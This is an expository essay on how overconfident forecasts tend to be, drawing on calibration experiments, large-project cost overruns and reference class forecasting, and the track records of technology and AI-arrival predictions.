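Soll and Klayman also found that some misses come from inconsistent range widths. Suppose a person's 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the answer 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of about 71% instead of 80%. But the main cause of misses was that ranges were too narrow overall, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

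More detailed questions don't always reduce overconfidence. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which some people spread probability over all the possible outcomes before saying how confident they were in a prediction, for example about a sports game. Hu and Simmons expected this to make people less overconfident, but it usually made them more so, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed.

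### Can a distribution be too wide and too sure?

A more radical objection is that people's beliefs aren't too narrow. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, asked people about chance events with known odds. In one, a ball bounces down through rows of pegs and lands in one of several bins, usually near the middle. People spread their probability too evenly across the bins, so their distributions were wider than the true one. Urminsky (2014), in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, found that people also overestimated the chance of extreme results in repeated events such as ten coin flips, though experts overestimated it less.

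Yet the ranges in Moore, Carter and Yang's experiments contained the outcome too rarely. A distribution can be wider than the real spread of outcomes and still too narrow for what the person knows, if it is centered in the wrong place. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating chance from ignorance. Commuting times in a city vary from person to person, however well one knows the city. Someone guessing a random commuter's time may also be wrong about the average, so her distribution has to allow for both. If commuting times have a standard deviation of ten minutes and her estimate of the average is typically off by ten, her distribution should have a standard deviation of about fourteen minutes (the square root of 10² + 10²).

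Soll and colleagues tested 960 people with questions about commuting times, incomes, home prices and other quantities in American cities, each divided into five categories. They asked half of the participants what share of cases fell in the most common category, whichever one that was. The average answer was 42%, and the true figure was 41%. The other participants picked the category they thought most common, then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen case fell in it. These estimates should have been lower, because participants might have picked the wrong category, but they averaged 41% when the true figure was only 28%. As a group, people judged how much cases varied almost perfectly but did not account for their own ignorance.

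Participants were aware that they might have picked the wrong category. Those who said they were "not at all confident" of their category gave lower probabilities and were well calibrated. But extremely confident participants gave their category a higher probability than equally confident people in the other group gave to the most common category. Even someone certain of having picked the right category would have no reason to do that. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. In the commuting example, averaging gives a standard deviation of ten minutes instead of fourteen.

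Reminding people of what they didn't know didn't help much either. In another of their experiments, some people were given the most common category for three questions, then had to answer three more without it. They didn't spread their probability any more widely than people who were given it for every question.

*Wide of the mark* therefore describes a special case. People know how a ball falls through pegs, so they can be wrong mainly about the arithmetic. Moore, Carter and Yang also found that people's distributions were too wide by a smaller margin when the wording presented the uncertainty as a lack of knowledge instead of chance. Most people would probably think of a technology's arrival date as an unknown fact, more like Mozart's year of birth than the path of a falling ball.

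### Do the studies reward honest ranges?

Sceptics also point out that most range studies give people little reason to report what they believe. Paying for every range that contains the true value would reward enormous ranges. If people were paid for being right exactly nine times in ten, they could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is sure to miss. Without a suitable reward, a perfectly calibrated person who wants to be informative will give narrow ranges and look overconfident. The interval score solves the payment problem in principle, because it rewards people for reporting their honest percentiles.

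The objection is weaker when people assign probabilities to bins, because they don't have to work out what a "90% range" means and can't make the bins' limits more informative by changing their answers. Soll and colleagues paid participants by a rule that rewarded honest probabilities, and still found the gap between 41% and 28%. The bonuses averaged less than a dollar, though, and the participants weren't experts. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters are experts, and they were also far too confident when they filled in bins. They may still concentrate their probability to look knowledgeable, but a misunderstanding about ranges can't explain their result.

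Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, measured how far people shifted their estimates when guessing too high was worse than guessing too low, or the reverse, without asking them to state probabilities. A traveler, for example, should leave earlier for the airport the less sure she is of how long the drive takes. Participants shifted their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified. Since no one asked them for a range, the wish to give an informative one is a poor explanation for this result.

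The sceptics are probably right that a single range question exaggerates overprecision. But a substantial part of it remains under other methods.

### What carries over to an arrival date

The failure to allow for ignorance should carry over most strongly, because nobody knows the right model for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models of progress, one centered on 2035 and the other on 2050, and luck adds a standard deviation of five years within each. Her overall standard deviation should be about nine years (the square root of 5² + 7.5²), but if she picks one model and uses only its spread, she will report five. Both models may also be wrong, so her range should be wider still, and she won't get the repeated feedback from which she might learn this.

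Small samples are also a serious problem, because there are few comparable technologies to remember. A range from the shortest to the longest development time among four earlier technologies has a hit rate of 60% by the formula above, assuming the new technology resembles them. Technologies that never arrived have no development time to remember, so the sample may also bias forecasts toward early arrival, and widening the range symmetrically wouldn't remove that bias.

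A vague milestone adds uncertainty that almanac questions don't have. If a lenient reading of "machines can do every job" suggests 2040 and a strict one suggests 2055, a forecaster who doesn't know which reading will count needs a range that includes both dates. People who allow too little for error in a distribution's center will probably allow too little for vagueness too, though none of these experiments tested vague questions.

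The temptation to give an informative answer depends more on the setting. An expert who gives a range in an interview has good reason to keep it narrow, and Ackerman and Goldsmith's results suggest that the temptation is greatest when she knows little and can't say so. Asking for the chance of arrival by a fixed year should remove much of that pressure. Asking separately for the years by which the chance reaches 10% and 90% resembles Soll and Klayman's two-question method. Surveys of AI researchers have used both forms, and the wording affects the answers. A widening factor taken from single-range questions would therefore probably be too large for these surveys.

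## What do overruns on large projects show about forecasts?

Before a government builds a railway or a company replaces its computer system, someone estimates the cost and the completion date, often several years ahead and with real money at stake. The accounts later show how far off the estimates were. Most of these estimates are single figures rather than 90% ranges, so nobody can check how often the outcome falls within the range. Comparing the estimates with the outcomes still shows whether they tend to be too high or too low, and how large the worst errors get.

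### Measuring an overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who taught at Oxford for many years, has built what he and his colleagues describe as the largest collection of such records. It started with 258 transport projects and now holds more than 16,000 of 23 types. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares costs across 11,011 of them.

An overrun is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. Its size depends on which estimate one uses. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at the final decision to go ahead, because he wants to know how well informed the decision makers were. He also adjusts for inflation. If a city approves a $100 million bridge and pays $150 million, but prices rise by 20% during construction, the bridge cost $125 million in the original prices and the overrun is 25%. The overrun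 would usually be larger if it included inflation or were measured from an early feasibility study.

The database covers only finished projects with reliable written records. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that organizations with good records probably also manage their projects better than average, so overruns elsewhere may be worse. Abandoned projects have no final cost and don't appear in the database.

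### The headline figures

Several figures from this database have become famous, mainly through *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), a book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. The best known is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. In a summary of the book, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% of projects finish on budget and 8.5% finish both on budget and on time, so about 39% keep to their budget but finish late, and only a little over half cost more than planned. The 2026 figures are similar, with 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) over budget.

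Reviewers disagree about which projects another figure, a mean cost overrun of 62%, covers. *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business applies it to all projects, while a review in The Wall Street Journal applies it to major building projects. The Journal's version fits the data better. In the 2026 figures, the mean for buildings is 58%, while the mean for all projects works out at about 51%, or 31% without the IT projects that make up nearly half of the total.

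The sources support the figures for nuclear power and IT. Extracts from the book in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* give nuclear plants a mean overrun of 120%. They also show that 18% of IT projects have overruns above 50%, with an average overrun of 447% in that group. The 2026 data give the same mean for nuclear plants and the same 18% share for IT projects.

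The table shows a selection of project types from a 2023 version of the database, which appears in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024).

| Project type | Mean overrun | On or under budget | Overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Rail | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Mining | 27% | 51% | 16% |
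| Roads | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Nuclear power and IT projects both have poor records on cost, but for different reasons. Only 3% of nuclear plants came in on or under budget, so their cost estimates are heavily biased downward. Most IT budgets are high enough. If 18% of IT projects average a 447% overrun and the mean for all IT projects is 73%, the other 82% must average about 9% under budget. Raising every IT budget by 73% would give most projects far too much money and still not cover the largest overruns.

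Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou attribute much of the variation in overruns between project types to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders can learn from each one, while most nuclear plants are largely one-off designs. A technology that nobody has built before is probably more like a nuclear plant in this respect.

### Why the mean says little when the tail is fat

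A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve. To measure how fat it is, researchers often fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its budget is:

P(cost ratio > *x*) = *x*^(−α), for *x* of 1 or more

A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 2, a quarter of the projects in the tail cost more than twice their budget and 1% cost more than ten times their budget. If α is 1, half cost more than twice their budget, 10% more than ten times and 1% more than a hundred times.

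When α is 2, the mean cost ratio is 2. Projects that cost between one and ten times their budget contribute 1.8 of this, and those that cost between ten and a hundred times contribute 0.18. When α is 1, each tenfold band contributes 2.3, because projects in each successive band are ten times rarer but have cost ratios ten times higher on average. The total therefore grows without limit, and the distribution has no finite mean.

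Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, fitted this distribution to 23 project types. They found that the tail mattered more than the typical overrun, and that only IT had an α of 1 or less, which implies an infinite average overrun. Actual spending is finite, so the distribution must stop applying at some point. Even so, the average of past IT overruns won't settle as more projects are added, because one new extreme overrun can shift it.

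Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported a mean overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects. By 2023 the database had grown to 5,403 IT projects, and the mean overrun was 73%. A different mix of projects may explain part of the rise.

The median overrun is much steadier than the mean because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are. For hydroelectric dams, the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives a mean cost overrun of 96% and a median of 32%. Someone who budgets for the mean allows for three times the overrun of a typical dam, but still not enough for the worst ones. Several percentiles are therefore more useful than either number alone.

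### Why planners underestimate

Kahneman and Tversky gave the best-known explanation, the planning fallacy. People plan a task by imagining its steps (the "inside view") and give too little weight to how similar tasks turned out (the "outside view"). *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own example. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members' estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

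The expert had made one of the optimistic estimates. He knew the history of similar projects but didn't use it until someone asked. The outside view gave a later date, a wider range of dates, and a large chance that the project would never be finished.

Some planners know the real cost and hide it, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. Cities compete for national funds, and a city that gives an honest estimate may lose to one whose plan looks cheaper. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs. One planner admitted that he had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant.

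Strategic misrepresentation makes overruns weaker evidence about what forecasters believe, because a planner who lies about a budget may privately have an accurate estimate and a sensibly wide range. Flyvbjerg suggests that optimism explains more where political pressure is low and deception explains more where it is high, but a project's accounts don't show which of them caused an overrun.

A third explanation is that managers ignore other projects because they believe their own is unique. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with an overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an overrun of 76% or more was 1% for projects scored one and 37%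 for projects scored ten.

The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or higher. For each one, they found a similar project that the same organization or industry had done earlier or was doing at the same time. One manager gave a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse package that his company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

The managers scored their projects after the work had ended, so some may have called a project unique to excuse its overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, though they think it unlikely. Their results suggest an effect on budgets, based on the 167 projects with cost data, but they found no link between uniqueness and delay in the 108 projects with schedule data.

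### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting applies the outside view systematically. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution.

Suppose a city estimates that a planned tunnel will cost $200 million, and ten similar tunnels had cost overruns of 35%, −5%, 90%, 10%, 0%, 190%, 20%, 5%, 60% and 15%. The forecaster first sorts the overruns.

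| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun | −5% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 90% | 190% |

Five of the ten tunnels had overruns of 15% or less, so the 50th percentile uplift is 15% and the budget becomes $230 million. Eight had overruns of 60% or less, so the 80th percentile uplift is 60% and the budget becomes $320 million. A government with hundreds of projects might budget near the middle of the distribution, since savings on some will help pay for overruns on others. To cover the total, it would need to use the mean, which is higher than the median here. A city with one tunnel and no spare money would want the $320 million budget.

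The mean overrun is 42%. If the worst tunnel had gone over by 690% instead of 190%, the mean would rise to 92%, but both uplifts would stay the same.

Ten projects are too few to estimate the 80th percentile reliably, though. If the new tunnel resembles the old ones, then by the ranking rule given earlier for remembered cases, it has a three in eleven (27%) chance of costing more than $320 million, not 20%. To bring that chance below 20%, the city would have to budget $380 million, the ninth-lowest value.

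The lowest and highest of the ten cases on the same list should contain the next one 82% of the time, so an 80% range for this $200 million tunnel runs from about $190 million to $580 million. Adding 15% to the estimate would correct the bias but would not show how widely the cost could vary.

Actual uplifts show how much the two corrections can differ. The uplifts for roads, rail, and bridges and tunnels come from Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper. The uplifts for dams come from *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which covers 245 dams.

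| Project type | 50th percentile uplift | 80th percentile uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Large dams | 26% | 99% |
| Olympic Games | 118% | 273% |

Rail budgets need a large increase to cover the median overrun, but only a little more to make an overrun fairly unlikely. Dam budgets need a smaller increase to cover the median overrun, but a very large one to make an overrun equally unlikely. Rail estimates are therefore more like those of Peter, the invented forecaster from earlier whose estimates were mostly biased, while dam estimates have more of Ruth's problem, which was that her ranges were too narrow.

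The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. Its first use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters had added 25% to a base estimate of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers applied the method's rail uplifts instead and got £357 million at the 50th percentile and £400 million at the 80th. Critics later noted that the tram cost more than the method had predicted, though a single miss is weak evidence against any forecast of this kind.

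Choosing the reference class is the hard part, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it gets harder for unfamiliar technologies. Engineers have begun to use the method to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, but *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) identifies the absence of any past fusion plants as the central difficulty. One alternative is to use overruns from another kind of project as a minimum. A Swedish official did this to estimate the cost risk of dismantling the country's reactors, which had almost no precedent. He used the overruns on roads and railways, reasoning that a longer and less familiar job could hardly be less risky. Such a minimum keeps forecasters from treating a new technology as less risky than a road or railway, but it can't show how much riskier the technology is.

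### The dispute over the data

Two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked this work in 2018. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, and both sides were unusually rude.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that measuring overruns from the decision to build inflates them, and preferred to measure from the budget when contracts are signed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is right for judging builders, but comes too late to show whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost. Their argument is stronger, because a forecast can only inform a decision if it is made beforehand. But the starting point still matters when comparing studies. In one Australian dataset of 542 projects, which measured costs mainly from contract award and left out 56 extreme cases, 34% went over budget, compared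 with 86% in Flyvbjerg's original transport sample.

They also argued that overruns come from complexity and from changes in scope, such as a city adding two stations to a line after approving it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that planners know such changes are common and should allow for them. They added that honest errors would make estimates too high about as often as too low, but cost estimates for transport projects were far more often too low.

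This reply is only partly convincing. A planner should allow for likely changes, but a city that chooses to build a bigger railway hasn't simply misjudged the cost of the smaller one. One-sided errors can also arise without bias in the estimator. Costs can triple but can't fall below zero, so the single most likely cost is usually lower than the median, and an honest engineer who reports it will underestimate the cost more than half the time. Selection has a similar effect, because a government that compares five honest estimates and funds the project that looks cheapest will tend to pick one whose cost the engineers happened to underestimate. Neither effect could easily explain why 97% of nuclear plants went over budget, but they could account for some of the milder overruns on roads.

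The third objection was that the original 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2002, and argued that the bias probably made overruns look too small. They replied that their results were highly statistically significant and that larger samples had confirmed them. Statistical significance is a poor answer, because it guards against chance, not against an unrepresentative sample. The larger samples are a better answer, but they confirm the direction of the errors more than their size. Between the early data and the 2023 version, the mean overrun fell from 20% to 16% for roads and from 45% to 34% for rail. In the early data, 86% of all the transport projects went over budget, compared with 58% of road projects and 71% of rail projects in the 2023 version.

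Outsiders can't easily settle the rest of the dispute, because many project owners share their records only under non-disclosure agreements. Most of the figures here also come from a single research group. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that large projects cost more than planned on average. That finding is secure, because even the Australian dataset had a mean overrun of 24%.

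### From budgets to arrival dates

Overruns are direct evidence of bias and fat tails, but only indirect evidence of overprecision. A forecast is overprecise when its range is too narrow, and a single budget figure has no range. Judging overprecision therefore requires knowing how sure the planners were.

Records from a few large projects suggest overprecision. California's planners put the cost of the state's high-speed railway between $32.8 billion and $33.6 billion, according to the extracts from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book. That range was less than 3% wide, although the planners attached no probability to it. By 2019 the state expected to pay $23 billion for one inland section, and finishing the line would cost roughly another $80 billion. Olympic budgets usually include a reserve of 10 to 15%, but half of all Games have gone over budget by more than 118%.

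*Overspend?* (2013), a study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, comes closest to providing a hit rate. Under the bell curve that most risk models assume, 99.3% of projects should have cost between 30% less and 25% more than their budgets. But 18% went over budget by more than 25%, so the range contained at most 82% of them. The range came from a standard formula, not the planners' own beliefs, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly overprecise.

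Delays resemble errors in forecast arrival dates more than cost overruns do, and delays seem to have thinner tails. The dams with a mean cost overrun of 96% had a mean schedule overrun of 42% and a median schedule overrun of 27%. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) also found a thinner tail for delays than for costs among nuclear projects, though a fifth of them took more than twice as long as planned. The James Webb Space Telescope, which needed much new technology, went 450% over budget but took 19 years instead of 12, a delay of 58%. Using IT cost overruns to estimate the uncertainty in a forecast date would therefore exaggerate it.

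A construction schedule is an imperfect guide to the date of an invention. Builders have a design, a start date and a deadline, and they predict their own work. A forecaster who dates an invention is usually predicting the work of other people, some of whom haven't started. The forecaster may also have no budget to win by being optimistic. In addition, an invention arrives as soon as any one of many teams succeeds, while a construction project depends on its own team. If ten teams each have a one-in-five chance of finishing within a decade, independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A forecaster who thinks only about the typical team's delays could easily give a date that is too late, which is the opposite of the error planners make.

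## How did earlier long-range technology forecasts turn out?

Old technology forecasts resemble today's timelines more closely than construction budgets do, but few of them can be scored. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for track records of forecasts at least ten years ahead, to learn how far the foundation Open Philanthropy should rely on such forecasts when making grants. He found little to learn from, because many forecasts were too vague to judge and others were hard to check against the facts. Forecasters seldom gave the probabilities needed to calculate a hit rate. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

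Muehlhauser adds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Brilliant or ridiculous old predictions are easy to find, so the useful studies take a whole set of dated forecasts and check every one.

### Will it exist by then?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, at least 80 should have arrived, so Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. But about 80% of their forecasts for computers and communications were correct. Albright suggests that steady trends in the cost and performance of these technologies were already visible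 in 1967.

Military forecasts from the 1990s have a better record. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions from five sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Nearly all the predictions were for 2020. Between four and ten senior Army scientists scored each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76, with predictions about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaging 0.87 and those about physical things, such as guns, armor and vehicles, averaging 0.65. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range technology forecasts can be quite accurate, and they recommend such forecasts to NATO's research managers in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

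Kott and Perconti's test is more useful to a research manager than to someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive. It counted a technology as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, had put it on sale or was using it experimentally. If a technology predicted for 2020 arrived in 2005, the forecast counted as a complete success, so the test could only catch forecasts that were too optimistic. The test also can't measure calibration, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and turned every "might" into a "will". Getting 76% right would show overconfidence in forecasters who were 95% sure, but not in those who were 75% sure. The forecasters did disagree with each other. Two of the five sources predicted aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while a third predicted no laser weapons on aircraft at all.

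Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious limitation that they did not count technologies nobody had predicted. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, included missed technologies when assessing the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of the magazine's picks had annual sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not picked did, three of them above $100 billion. An unforeseen technology has in effect arrived earlier than anyone expected, so scoring only the technologies on a forecaster's list leaves out many early arrivals.

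Forecasts did much worse on a stricter test. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. By this standard, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

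The 76% and the 14% can both be right, because it is much easier to predict whether a technology will exist by 2020 than when it will arrive. Fye's forecasters gave single years, not ranges, so their results don't directly measure overprecision. But an 80% range of six years either side of those twenty-year forecasts would have been badly overprecise. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early.

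### Experts and simple models on energy costs

Energy researchers have asked experts for percentiles, and the experts' answers allow a more direct test of overprecision. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' ranges for the costs of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated the ranges that four simple statistical models would have given, using only the data available when each forecast began.

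Some of these models used Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. For example, if the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, an eightfold increase in total production, which is three doublings, cuts the cost by about half. Other models used a version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Both kinds extrapolate past rates of improvement without using any information about the engineering.

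The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research center, reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were therefore centered less accurately, and they were probably also too narrow. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges are generally narrower than the models'.

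For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost. Quartz named solar and onshore wind as two that became cheaper than expected. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Because the five misses may share this cause, they are only weak evidence of a lasting bias. The forecasts also covered ten years at most. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

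Cost forecasts may be more accurate when experts rate a technology's characteristics instead of estimating its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customized. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is a form of reference class forecasting in which experts judge only what they can observe now. But the researchers tested it on technologies whose costs they already knew, which is easier than forecasting.

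### What wind experts did after their ranges failed

Ryan Wiser, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led two surveys of wind power experts five years apart. For the first, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016), 163 experts estimated the future cost of electricity from a typical new wind farm. Each gave a median and an 80% range, from a low-cost case to a high-cost case.

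By 2019 the cost had fallen below that range. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, estimated that costs had fallen since 2014 by 28 to 36% for onshore wind and 28 to 49% for offshore wind, depending on the data source. Both falls were far larger than the median expert had predicted, even in the low-cost case. The median forecast was a fall of 24 to 30% by 2030, so costs fell in five years by roughly as much as the experts had expected in sixteen.

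The experts foresaw much of what would happen, but not how fast. They named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, and within five years typical turbines had achieved 44 to 48% of the growth the experts expected over sixteen. Wiser and colleagues also point to auctions, which pushed developers to bid lower prices. In the survey, the experts were told to ignore interest rates and steel prices. Both turned out to be favorable, but accounting for them only slightly narrows the gap between the forecasts and what happened.

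Extrapolating from past wind costs would not have helped. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35 to 46%. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so a trend line would have pointed upward, but the experts correctly expected the trend to reverse.

In 2020, Wiser's team surveyed 140 experts. The table compares their cost forecasts for 2050 with the earlier ones, as percentage falls from the starting year. The figures span onshore, fixed offshore and floating offshore wind.

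| Survey | Starting year | Median forecast for 2050 | Low-cost case for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014 | 35–41% lower | More than 50% lower |
| 2020 | 2019 | 37–49% lower | 54–64% lower |

The experts started from the new, lower cost and predicted roughly the same percentage falls as before, so their median forecasts for 2050 were 43 to 54% lower in dollars than those made in 2015. Wiser and colleagues found that the high-cost case had also changed little in percentage terms. The experts had therefore lowered their ranges substantially but hardly widened them. An unchanged percentage range becomes narrower in dollars when the starting cost falls. A gap of 15 percentage points is $12 per megawatt-hour if the cost starts at $80, and about $8 if it starts at $55.

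The experts were clearly right to move the ranges, since the starting cost had changed, but leaving the percentages alone is harder to defend. Their new median for onshore wind implied that costs would fall by about 13% per doubling, which matches the long-term record and means they treated the previous five years as an exception. That may be a good central estimate. But costs had just fallen faster than a forecast that was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being beaten, and after such a miss forecasters should allow for more surprises in both directions. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the 2020 ranges may still understate the uncertainty.

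The miss is only moderate evidence of overprecision. Onshore and offshore wind share suppliers, lenders and many engineers, so their outcomes aren't fully independent, and even well-calibrated 80% ranges should miss one time in five. Among the 2015 experts, those with lower estimates and a bigger gap between their low and median figures were more accurate. That was almost guaranteed once costs had fallen so far, so it doesn't show that the same people would do better next time.

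### Predictions of human-level AI before 2012

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the field began. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions and found that they most often put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and looked just like non-expert predictions and past predictions that had failed.

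The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and AGI researchers work specifically on building it.)

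| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People outside the field gave much later dates, and the researchers trying to build general AI gave the earliest. These differences don't show which group was more accurate, and the disagreement within each group is more informative about overprecision. Among the other AI researchers, about a quarter expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years and nearly another quarter in more than 75. If each had put a narrow range around their own date, most of those ranges would have to miss the actual date.

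It can be rational to keep predicting success in about twenty years, a habit for which critics often mock AI researchers. Suppose a breakthrough has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, whatever has happened so far. The median forecast is then twenty years away in the first year and still twenty years away a decade later. But the 80% range runs from about 3 to about 66 years ahead. Someone who keeps moving the date back in this way is consistent only if their range is that wide, and people who say "in about twenty years" rarely mean such a wide range.

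Published predictions are also a biased sample of what researchers believed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists supports this. It covered many more people than are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's data counted the whole survey as a single prediction. The failed early public predictions are therefore better evidence about the people who made them than about the field.

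The predictions also came without probabilities, so they have no hit rate. Many of the later ones are not due yet, since a forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 falls due between 2027 and 2037. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied several predictions in detail and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that all kinds of AI predictions needed more uncertainty.

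### Late fusion and early solar

Nuclear fusion is the standard example of a technology that takes longer than forecast. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later there was still no commercial fusion plant. When the governments behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start experiments in about 2016. In 2024 the project announced a new plan to start research in 2034. ITER's delay is partly an ordinary construction overrun, whereas Bhabha's forecast was about solving the underlying scientific problem.

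Solar power, by contrast, progressed faster than modelers expected. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests several reasons. Modelers relied on old data, often left out learning curves such as Wright's law, and built in limits on how fast solar could spread and how cheap it could get. A minimum cost is a particularly bad choice for a model that is supposed to show uncertainty, because a model that doesn't let the cost fall below $50 gives no probability to $40.

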